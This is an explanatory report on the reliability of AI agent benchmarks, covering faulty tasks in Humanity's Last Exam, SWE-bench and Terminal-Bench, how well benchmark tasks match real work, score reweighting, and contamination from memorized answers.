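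The effect gets stronger as models improve. If models solved 95% of the sound tasks, about 49 sound tasks would remain alongside the same 30 faulty ones, and 38% of the collection would be faulty. A maker using the same filter and contributors would therefore need a much stricter review each year to keep the fault rate constant.

The filter also changes which faults remain. A task with weak tests is easy to pass, so it tends to drop out, while a task with a wrong answer or an impossible requirement stays in. Audits that cover only the tasks models fail have the same bias. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, but we can infer little from this about the fault rate in the tasks that o3 solved every time.

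### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest real case of this kind of filtering. It is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, mostly with short answers that a grader compares with an answer key. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the questions through an open call, with prizes for the best ones. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached the reviewers.

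The models therefore stopped about 81% of the attempts, almost the same as in the example above. If the answer key was wrong, a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong, and the question would go through. This was hard for reviewers to catch because many of the questions need hours of specialist work, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

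People disagree about how many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published papers and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Phan and colleagues then ran their own checks and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when they relied on a single expert. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether one expert's objection is enough or several people have to discuss it first.

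The largest check so far comes from Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts examine all 2,500 questions and compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models. They accepted 668 questions as they stood. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and a third group chose or combined their proposals, which gave 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues could not settle the other 689, often because the question left out an assumption or needed expertise they didn't have.

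One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what fraction of the draft's proposals the target accepts when the two are the same model. The answer key gave "less than 1", because graphics chips can round the same calculation in slightly different ways. But the question was supposed to test the theory, in which the answer is exactly 1.

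Some of the 1,143 revised questions only had a mistake in the explanation, which doesn't affect anyone's score, so they shouldn't all be counted as faulty. The scores give a better estimate of the share that were. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 9.95 on the full text-only set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 24–29% for the other six models in the published comparison.

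These estimates imply a rough error rate for the original submissions. If 15% of the questions that passed the filter were faulty, only about 3% of the 70,000 attempts needed to be faulty, or about 5% if the true figure was 26%. This assumes that the later review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate. It presumably removed more of the faulty ones, so the real share among submissions was probably higher. Contributors could also reword a question and try again, which gave them more chances to produce one that confused the models. Still, the contributors didn't have to be careless for the benchmark to end up with this many errors.

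The scores on the repaired questions also fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of them right, compared with 43.3% for the whole corrected set, and Grok 4.1 got 43.1%, compared with 29.0%. Models should still do badly on these questions after the repair if they were unusually hard, so many of them had apparently seemed hard only because the answer key was wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, so some of the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, though experts made the final decisions. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full set, near the lower end of the range, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

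Correcting the questions raised the scores but left the seven models in the same order. The weaker models gained about as much as the stronger ones, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank slightly, from 20 points to 19. The gap would have grown if the errors had removed the same share of every model's correct answers. The original scores therefore gave the right ranking of these models but overstated how far AI was from expert knowledge by 8 to 12 points.

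"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) now has several versions, so a score on it means little unless the person quoting it names the version. The organisers ran a bug bounty, inviting people to report errors, and introduced HLE-Rolling, which they update over time. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had checked, and Zhai and colleagues published their own version.

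### Terminal-Bench's check of its hardest tasks

Terminal-Bench asks for tasks that models fail, so it faces the same risk. Its review is much more thorough than a five-minute check. Bauer, one of its reviewers, later checked whether the hardest tasks in the released set were possible to solve. Most were, but a small number were not, even though each had passed every stage of review.

In some faulty tasks, the instruction did not match what the verifier checked. In others, the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution required.

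Bauer also ran tasks in parallel and back to back, which exposed faults in reference solutions and verifiers that a single clean run had not. When the team looked at failures across the whole set, it found that some agents had been capable of the work but had run out of time or computing power. These failures had looked like a lack of ability when each task was viewed separately. In version 4.0, the team raised the limits for the whole benchmark, repaired some tasks and removed others.

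Bauer does not give the number of unsolvable tasks, so Terminal-Bench's fault rate can't be compared with the others. Bauer's employer, Snorkel AI, contributes to the benchmark and sells similar data. But Bauer's account shows that checking each task separately is not enough, even with several rounds of human review.

### Whether the builder or the method matters more

The table lists how each benchmark was built and what auditors found. The audits varied greatly in depth, so only large differences between their figures mean much.

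| Benchmark | Who built it | Where the tasks and verifiers came from | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | AI company, from an academic collection | Merged code changes and their tests, screened by developers | At least 16% of tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | Data vendor | Merged code changes and their tests, with edited instructions | 27–34% of public tasks |
| DeepSWE | Data vendor | Written from scratch, with hand-written verifiers | 4 of 113 reference solutions failed |
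| Humanity's Last Exam | Nonprofit and data vendor, through an open call | Written by contributors, kept only if models failed | Estimates from 15% to 29% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Open community, with vendor contributions | Written by contributors, with several stages of review | "A small number" unsolvable |

The SWE-bench family is useful here because different groups built its benchmarks using largely the same method. A university group collected the original tasks, an AI company screened them for Verified, and a data vendor built Pro. All three relied on tests from merged pull requests, and auditors found the same mismatch between tests and instructions in each. As OpenAI convincingly explains, programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and don't try to allow for every other correct solution.

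Data vendors built both SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, but used different methods. In Datacurve's audit, DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers had error rates more than twenty times lower than those of SWE-bench Pro's verifiers. The exact ratio is unreliable because the sample was small and Datacurve has an interest in the result, but Kim's check of all 113 DeepSWE tasks also found only a few problems. That check would not have caught verifiers that reject correct alternative solutions, so DeepSWE could still have more faults than the check found.

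Tasks written from scratch can also be faulty. People wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam specifically to test models, and at least 15% of the answers are disputed. The filter used to select questions and the short review caused this problem. An AI company or data vendor that selected questions the same way would probably have had the same problem.

The evidence therefore suggests that the construction method matters more than the type of builder, at least for this kind of fault. The most important factors seem to be whether someone wrote the verifier for the task, whether the maker kept only tasks that models failed, and how much checking followed. The evidence is limited because nobody has yet audited community-built, lab-built and vendor-built benchmarks with the same procedure.

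A benchmark's builder decides whether anyone else can audit it. Kim could test DeepSWE for less than a dollar because Datacurve had published its tasks, reference solutions and verifiers. Nobody outside Cognition can test FrontierCode this way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the public tasks, so the fault rate in the private ones is unknown.

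## Checking how far the tasks represent real work

A benchmark with sound tasks can still mislead people if those tasks don't resemble the work they care about. A set of tasks can represent only a particular body of work, although makers often describe theirs as "real-world". The main benchmarks draw on different bodies of work.

SWE-bench draws on bug reports from open-source projects, cline-bench on the sessions of one tool's users, Terminal-Bench 3.0 on paid work that an agent can do from the command line, and GDPval on mostly digital occupations in the United States. None of these is meant to represent all employment, which includes nursing, cooking and driving. A set of tasks can represent one kind of work well and another badly. A model's score on fixing bugs in Python libraries is good evidence of how well it can maintain such libraries, weaker evidence of how well it can build new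 websites, and very weak evidence of how well it can do a lawyer's work.

### Coverage and proportion

**Coverage** is the share of categories in a stated list that have at least one task. **Proportion** is the share of tasks in each category. A benchmark with 98 bug fixes, one new feature and one configuration job covers all three kinds of work, but its score depends almost entirely on bug fixing.

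Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, classified the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks by job family and work activity. They took both sets of categories from O\*NET, the US database of jobs that OpenAI used to plan GDPval. There are 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, and 41 work activities, such as getting information and working with computers, which occur in many different jobs.

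GPT-5 read each task's instruction alongside the two lists and picked every entry that applied. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only a sample of tasks from each of the larger benchmarks, adding five at a time until new tasks brought in few new categories. For SWE-bench they used 300 of the 2,294 tasks. The table shows their results for four benchmarks and for the whole set, with counts calculated from the percentages.

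| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered, of 23 | Work activities covered, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 (13.0%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 4 (17.4%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 232 | 9 (39.1%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. Terminal-Bench has about a tenth as many tasks as SWE-bench but covers three times as many job families. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, covers only two. Terminal-Bench also covers more than twice as many job families as SWE-bench Pro, but the same number of activities. These figures describe an early version of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench sought a wider range of fields for version 3.0, so its coverage may well be higher now.

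GDPval has the best coverage of the four, which is unsurprising because OpenAI chose its occupations from the same database. Even so, it includes tasks from fewer than half of the job families. Wang and colleagues kept the families that consist largely of physical work, so a benchmark of computer tasks could hardly cover them all.

Coverage is a generous measure, because one task is enough to cover a category. If a single GDPval task involved legal work, the whole legal family would count as covered. This also makes coverage sensitive to labelling mistakes. Wang and colleagues had people check GPT-5's labels, and they disagreed with about one in ten, though the paper describes the check inconsistently. The main text reports 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. The appendix reports 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%.

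A labeling error rate of 10% hardly affects an estimate that most tasks involve programming, but it can inflate the number of job families a benchmark appears to cover. In a sample of 300 tasks, about 30 labels may be wrong, and any one of them could add a family that the benchmark doesn't cover. If one of SWE-bench's three families was counted by mistake, the benchmark's coverage drops by a third.

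Most of the disagreements were about two benchmarks, GAIA and ColBench, whose instructions often leave the kind of work unclear. An instruction to build a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to media or to computing. GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, covers 47.8% of job families, the same as GDPval. ColBench covers 43.5%, even though Wang and colleagues criticise its automatically generated tasks as simplified fragments of real work. Coverage of these benchmarks may therefore be high partly because vague tasks are easy to place in several families.

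### How benchmark tasks compare with US jobs

The findings on proportion are more robust. Wang and colleagues calculate that computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment, but the benchmarks concentrate overwhelmingly on this family. The table shows three other families that involve a lot of computer work.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
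|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The last column shows shares of 19,179 examples. This total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task counts once for each family it touches. Legal work's share comes to only about 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks. The middle column is approximate because a language model also judged which duties are digital.

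Benchmark tasks also cluster around two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Interaction with other people is part of most jobs but is nearly absent from the benchmarks. Some of this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a benchmark that tests negotiation or supervision needs another party to respond, and a simulated colleague is harder to build than a set of files.

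Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does. Agent developers prefer work that is easy to describe in writing and check automatically, such as programming. They also mention a good argument for the emphasis on programming, which is that software can do work in many other fields. An agent that programs well might automate part of an accountant's job without being tested on accounting. But its programming score wouldn't show whether it had applied the right accounting rule.

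The mismatch is a fault only if someone uses the benchmarks to draw conclusions about work in general. SWE-bench is meant to test software engineering, and its low coverage of US jobs doesn't make it a worse test of that. But a company that wants to know whether agents can do legal work will find very little evidence in these benchmarks.

### Comparing TerminalWorld with Terminal-Bench

A benchmark can also be unrepresentative within its own field. Chu and colleagues argue that this is true of Terminal-Bench, because experts who write tasks by hand tend towards artificial puzzles. They claim that their own benchmark, TerminalWorld, which they built from public terminal recordings, is closer to what people do at a terminal. They offer two main pieces of evidence.

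The reference solutions for TerminalWorld's 1,530 tasks use 1,280 different commands, and 91% of these never appear in Terminal-Bench's solutions. The missing commands include tools for managing cloud services and groups of containers. However, the comparison covers only 241 Terminal-Bench tasks, from versions 1.0 and 2.0, and a collection more than six times as large will naturally contain many more rare commands. The figure also counts a command that occurs once the same as one that occurs in hundreds of tasks, so the 115 or so shared commands could still account for most of what people type. Agents often solved TerminalWorld's tasks with different commands from the original author's, so a missing command doesn't necessarily mean a missing skill.

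Only 14 of Chu and colleagues' 1,530 tasks (0.9%) involve automated software delivery, which they describe as ubiquitous in developers' routines and underrepresented in Terminal-Bench. Containers are better covered, with 184 tasks (12%).

The second piece of evidence is that scores on the two benchmarks barely agree. The correlation is 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chu and colleagues conclude that TerminalWorld measures different abilities. But the correlation rests on only eight models:

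| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | TerminalWorld, 200 reviewed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.5% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0% | 49.0% |

Six of the eight models are within six points of each other on Terminal-Bench. Chance can easily reorder scores this close, so the correlation would probably be low even if the two benchmarks tested the same thing. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8.

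GPT-5.5 also has a large effect on the result. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.57. Its Terminal-Bench score comes from OpenAI, which ran it in its own agent, Codex, at a very high reasoning setting. Chu and colleagues ran it on TerminalWorld in the plainer Terminus agent at the default medium setting. Among the five models that used Terminus on both benchmarks, the correlation is about 0.49, though five models are too few to establish much. The change of agent doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's drop, because the model scored only 48.5% on TerminalWorld when Chu and colleagues ran it in Codex. The reasoning setting may have mattered more.

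The failures are better evidence that TerminalWorld tests something distinct. In 55.3% of the failed attempts, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One task required a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. An agent spent 56 rounds building the file by hand, although two programs for making DjVu files were already installed. Knowing that such programs exist is part of competent terminal work, and a benchmark with a narrower range of tools would test that knowledge less.

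It is still doubtful that the recordings show ordinary work. People chose to make and publish them, often to teach something or show off a tool, and Chu and colleagues describe most of them as "pre-planned showcases". People are more likely to record a demonstration of an interesting tool than a ten-minute search for a typo in a settings file. The filters also removed recordings that used text editors, which programmers use constantly, and the 200 reviewed tasks lean towards longer and more specialised work. TerminalWorld is therefore a sample of what people like to demonstrate at a terminal, filtered for what a container can reproduce. It is a useful complement to Terminal-Bench but not a neutral standard for judging it.

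### Reweighting a score

An overall pass rate is an average, in which each kind of work counts in proportion to its number of tasks:

overall pass rate = sum over all categories of (share of tasks × pass rate in that category)

A reader whose work has a different mix of tasks can substitute their own share for each type. Suppose model A passes 80% of bug fixes, 50% of new features and 30% of configuration tasks, and model B passes 70%, 60% and 50%.

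| Mix of bug fixes, features and configuration | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 69% | 66% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 53% | 60% |

Model A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 69 under the first mix and 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 53 under the second. Its total falls by 16 points even though its three component scores stay the same, and model B becomes the better choice.

Differences this large between categories do occur. On TerminalWorld, the eight models passed an average of 87.5% of the tasks about setting up a development environment but only 28.1% of those about making software run faster. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Kimi K2.6 by five points overall, but Kimi did better on scripting and automation, with 46.9% to Opus's 37.5%. Someone who mostly writes scripts might prefer Kimi for that reason, but the preference would rest on a difference of three tasks, since Kimi passed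 15 of the 32 and Opus passed 12.

Reweighting can correct the proportions of a benchmark but not gaps in its coverage. If a benchmark has no configuration tasks, there is no pass rate to reweight. If it has only two, giving them 30% of the weight makes the overall score depend heavily on luck. This is a good reason to include a reasonable number of tasks in every category that matters, including less common ones, and to publish a pass rate for each.

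The method also relies on the tasks in a category being similar to the reader's own. Fixing a Django bug that the maintainers discussed for a week isn't a good stand-in for fixing a crash in a small company's booking form.

### What people ask coding agents to do

To reweight a score, the reader needs to know the real mix of work. Until recently, little public information about that mix existed for coding agents, but several studies in 2026 used records of actual requests.

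In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled about 20,000 coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026, spread evenly over the days. They identified 14,603 as related to code and had a language model label each by task, technical field, setting and type of user. They labelled 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro the same way. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the benchmark tasks but 13.8% of the users' labelled requests.

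That second figure covers only the 7,590 of 14,603 coding sessions that were labelled by type of task. The rest did not fit a single category. This can't explain the gap, because even if every unlabelled session had been a bug fix, the share would be about 55%, still below the benchmarks' 67.4%.

Shi and colleagues also measure how far the whole mix of tasks differs, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares, and it equals the fraction of tasks in one mix that would have to change category to match the other. In the reweighting example above, the shares differ by 40, 20 and 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.40. On detailed task types, the distance from the users' requests was 0.79 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.85 for SWE-bench Verified, compared with only 0.23 and 0.27 on broad technical fields. Both benchmarks therefore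 differ from this traffic mainly in what the programmer wants done, and less in the technology involved.

A second study comes from JetBrains, which makes programming software. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analyses about 14,000 messages from 4,782 sessions in the company's products and classifies the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A third source, *SWE-chat* (2026), is a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. The table compares the results.

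| What was classified | Bug fixing or debugging | New features or new code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro tasks | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| Messages from JetBrains users | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| SWE-chat prompts | 12.1% | 12.1% |

The studies define their categories differently, so small differences between them mean little. But bug fixes and new features make up 94% of SWE-bench Pro, 45% of the JetBrains messages and 24% of the SWE-chat prompts. In the other messages, people asked agents to explain code, make plans, review changes or run programs. The most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding code, at 18.2%. Another 12.6% concerned Git. Cline-bench could hardly test those requests, because its builders remove Git from every task.

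The figures for SWE-bench are consistent. Shi and colleagues found that 67.4% of the tasks overall are bug fixes. If 39.1% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are bug fixes, then about 93% of the other 800 must be too. A benchmark can include far fewer bug fixes, as SWE-bench Pro does, and still omit most of what users ask for.

No single usage log can serve as the standard. Slinko and colleagues applied their classifier to three public collections and found a different mix of requests in each. One was close to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning, while another consisted mostly of short instructions to run something. They conclude that no universally realistic benchmark exists. A benchmark maker should name the intended users, the product, the kind of session and the date, then measure what those users do. The date matters because people's requests change as agents improve.

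The choice of categories also affects the answer. When Slinko and colleagues classified long SWE-chat sessions with their own labels, planning and running programs dominated, whereas under SWE-chat's own labels, understanding code was the most common specific request. Part of the difference arises because they included only sessions with at least three messages. Their labels are also uncertain, since three language models agreed on only 76% of them. Trace2Eval's labels probably have similar problems. Its category names are translated from Chinese, which suggests that its users are mostly Chinese. Because the sources are so different, their agreement that bug fixing is a minority of what people ask for is more convincing than any single percentage.

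### How people phrase their requests

A benchmark can have the right mix of work and still describe it differently from the way users do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 first requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave little more than the problem itself, as in "this crashes on empty input—fix it". Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse. The rest usually included details such as how to reproduce a bug or what the correct behaviour would be.

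Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, keeping the code and the tests the same. The pass rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although the models around it were so close that the change could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the effect of adding one piece of information at a time. Stating the desired behaviour raised pass rates on bug fixes by about eight points, but steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. A casual tone also made no measurable difference in most cases.

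This suggests that ordinary benchmark scores somewhat overstate how well models do for terse users. But some of the drop may come from the grading. If a rewritten request leaves out what the program should do, the hidden tests may check for something the model could not have known. A real user would look at the result and ask for a correction, while the test counts it as a failure.

Real work often involves this kind of exchange. Half of the JetBrains sessions contained a single message, but a third contained three or more. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several messages and sent them to the agents one at a time. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved. A single-message benchmark could therefore give a fair estimate of success rates but understate the bill for a company that pays by usage.

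### Selecting tasks that models fail

Keeping only the tasks that current models fail raises the share of faulty ones. It also changes what a score means, even when every task is sound.

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks from its users, and model A solves 900 of them. The company keeps only the 100 that A failed as its benchmark. Model B solves 850 of the original 1,000, including 40 of those 100.

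| | All 1,000 tasks | The 100 tasks that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 85% | 40% |

Model A is better for the company's users, but B scores 40 points higher on the benchmark. The benchmark measures how often a model succeeds where A failed, which favours a model with different weaknesses from A's, even if it has more of them. In practice, A would probably pass a few of the 100 tasks on a second attempt, because agents' results vary from run to run, but it would still be at a large disadvantage.

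Cline accurately describes Cline-bench as "derived from actual Cline user sessions", but the sessions are not typical, because Pash and his colleagues look for those in which a leading model got stuck. A score would therefore measure how well a model handles cases that defeated another model, not how often it succeeds for Cline's users.

Cline's users can choose among many models, so a benchmark built from their failed sessions can also favour less popular models. Suppose users run model A in 800 sessions and model B in 200, and each model fails 10% of the time. The benchmark then contains 80 of A's failures and 20 of B's. If the two models fail on unrelated tasks, A solves 18 of the 100 (90% of B's failures) and B solves 72 (90% of A's), even though they are equally good. In practice, both models tend to fail on hard tasks, so the gap would be smaller, but B would still have an advantage.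 Cline could reduce the problem by recording which model failed on each task and publishing separate scores.

Terminal-Bench's approach is less one-sided because its target for version 3.0, a pass rate of at most 30%, applies to the leading models as a group. The target could still disadvantage the models that contributors and reviewers used for testing relative to models released later, which would make progress look somewhat faster than it was.

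The target has a bigger effect on the absolute scores. Contributors and reviewers selected the tasks to be "well beyond the current frontier of model ability", so they intended scores to be low. The best agent's 34.4% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do about a third of the terminal work that people are paid for. If the maker replaces easy tasks with harder ones whenever models improve, the top score can stay near 30% for years while agents take over more and more ordinary work.

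Even a benchmark built to match real use can involve some of this selection. Shi and colleagues first chose 300 sessions whose mix closely matched the overall traffic, with a distance of only 0.02 on detailed task types. They then removed trivial edits, simple questions and requests that only involved setup, which left 129 tasks. They tried to preserve the mix in this step, but they published distances only for the 300 candidates. Because people do ask simple questions and request small edits, the final set is probably harder than the traffic it came from.

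### Whether a frontier test should mirror ordinary use

Makers of difficult benchmarks can reasonably reply that they aren't trying to represent average work. If every leading model passes 95% of everyday tasks, a representative benchmark is little use for identifying the best one or measuring how fast the field is progressing. A hard test can also give early warning of abilities that don't yet matter in daily use but soon will.

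Rare tasks can be more important than common ones. Slinko and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks should match real use, make an explicit exception for work such as reviewing code for security flaws or running commands that could destroy data. They recommend testing these tasks separately, with enough of each kind and a separate score. A benchmark that matched how often people make such requests might include only one or two, so a dangerous weakness would barely affect the average.

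This is a good defence of hard tests, but not of every use of their scores. Terminal-Bench 3.0 scores are suitable for comparing agents on difficult terminal work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much of a system administrator's job an agent can do or how often it will satisfy a typical user.

Ordinary tasks may also separate models better than the reply implies, if the scoring is finer than pass or fail. On Trace2Eval's 129 tasks, a language model graded each result on its accuracy, code quality and ease of use. Nine models running in Claude Code got between 76.6% and 92.4% of the available points. Fable 5 scored highest, but in the same agent it passed only 33.8% of Terminal-Bench 3.0. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure a difference in difficulty, but someone who saw only one of them could easily get the wrong impression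 of the system.

A benchmark maker can get both kinds of information by keeping some of the tasks that the difficulty filter rejects. In the earlier example, the company could add a random sample of 100 from the 900 tasks that model A solved. Model B solved 810 of those 900, so it should pass about 90 of the sample. Weighting the two groups by their original sizes gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, B's true pass rate on the users' tasks. The same calculation gives 90% for A. The company would run 200 tasks instead of 1,000, and it could still report the hard ones separately.

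## Keeping answers away from the models being tested

Even a sound, representative task can measure very little if the model has already seen the answer. **Contamination** is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers before or during the test. It happens in three main ways.

- **Source exposure:** the model's training data contained the material behind the task before anyone built the benchmark. A developer that trains on public code will usually include Django, for example, along with its past bug fixes.
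- **Benchmark leakage:** the finished benchmark, including its tests or reference solutions, enters the training data after publication.
- **Lookup:** an agent finds the answer during the test, either online or in files that the makers left in its environment.

Tasks mined from public projects are vulnerable to all three. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. More than half of the fixes were still present in later versions of the projects, so a model can be trained on the answer even if its developer downloads only the latest code.

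| Type of task | Source exposure | Benchmark leakage | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined from public projects, such as SWE-bench | High for fixes older than the model's training data | High once published | High, through the project's history or the web |
| Openly contributed, such as Terminal-Bench | Low if the author invents the problem | High, since the tasks and solutions are public | High if the agent has internet access |
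| Privately written, such as GDPval | Low unless the expert reuses published work | Low until someone publishes or leaks the task | Low while the task stays private |

Some benchmarks fall between these types. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private but builds them from open-source projects, so an agent may still find the change the original project merged.

### What models remember about SWE-bench Verified

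When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it also published a test of what models had memorized from the benchmark. It used GPT-5 to probe three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out any memorized details from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply.

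A judge model assessed how much new information about the task each reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in the cases rated "strong", and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

All three models reproduced details or fixes from some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini produced the corrected text patterns and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had deleted. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that another Django fix had added. The hint it was given revealed most of the fix by saying that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, but GPT-5.2 also included the check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

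These examples don't always show how the model learned the answer. Claude's comment came from Astropy's public code, so exposure to that code could explain it just as well as benchmark leakage.

Another Django task shows how such knowledge can raise a score. Its hidden tests require a new parameter, edit_only, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. Contamination therefore helps especially on tasks with overly strict tests, where a model can reproduce a detail from its training data that it could not have inferred from the instruction.

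OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model had memorized. Even with that number, we could not calculate how inflated the scores were, because a model might have solved some of the memorized tasks anyway. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%, and had memorized the fix for 100 of those. The inflation depends on how many of the 100 it could have solved without having memorized the fix.

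| Remembered tasks it could have solved anyway | Score without memory | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 68% | 2 points |
| 30 of 100 | 56% | 14 points |
| None | 50% | 20 points |

A recall test can also miss contamination. A model may be unable to recite a fix but still know which file to look in.

### How much contamination raises scores

The most direct way to measure how contamination affects scores is to contaminate a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports doing this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% across six science and mathematics benchmarks. Training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks gave 53.3%, which is 10.8 points higher. But the same model scored 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean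 examples, so a high score alone isn't evidence of contamination.

With existing models, researchers have to estimate the effect indirectly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example. The scores of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect of the individual changes.

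Odd names could make any program harder to understand, so Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection that keeps adding new GitHub issues. They used only issues created after the models' release. The models needed more steps when these tasks were disguised but solved about as many as they did without the disguise. This is good evidence that familiarity raised the SWE-bench Verified scores, although the two collections may differ in other ways. Some of that familiarity is legitimate. A programmer who has used Django for years can navigate it faster too, and someone who wants an agent for Django work would want to count that advantage.

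Chen and colleagues also ran a recall test in which human experts gave each model the bug report piece by piece. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the actual fix or tests in more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing, because the higher one also counts naming the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% on outside projects.

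Testers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This doesn't work well on SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes are older than the cutoffs of current models. Wu and colleagues instead looked for fixes that the projects had later removed or rewritten, since a model that saw only recent code would not have seen these. When they kept only such tasks, the pass rates of the top ten submissions on medium-difficulty problems fell by more than 20% in relative terms (a drop from 50% to 40% would be 20%).

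Wu and colleagues also report that the drop shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. The top ten submissions are presumably recent, so the two results probably cover different sets of tasks or submissions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trend could mean newer models depend less on memory. But code that a project later rewrote may also be harder to fix in the first place, which would make older, weaker models look more contaminated than they were.

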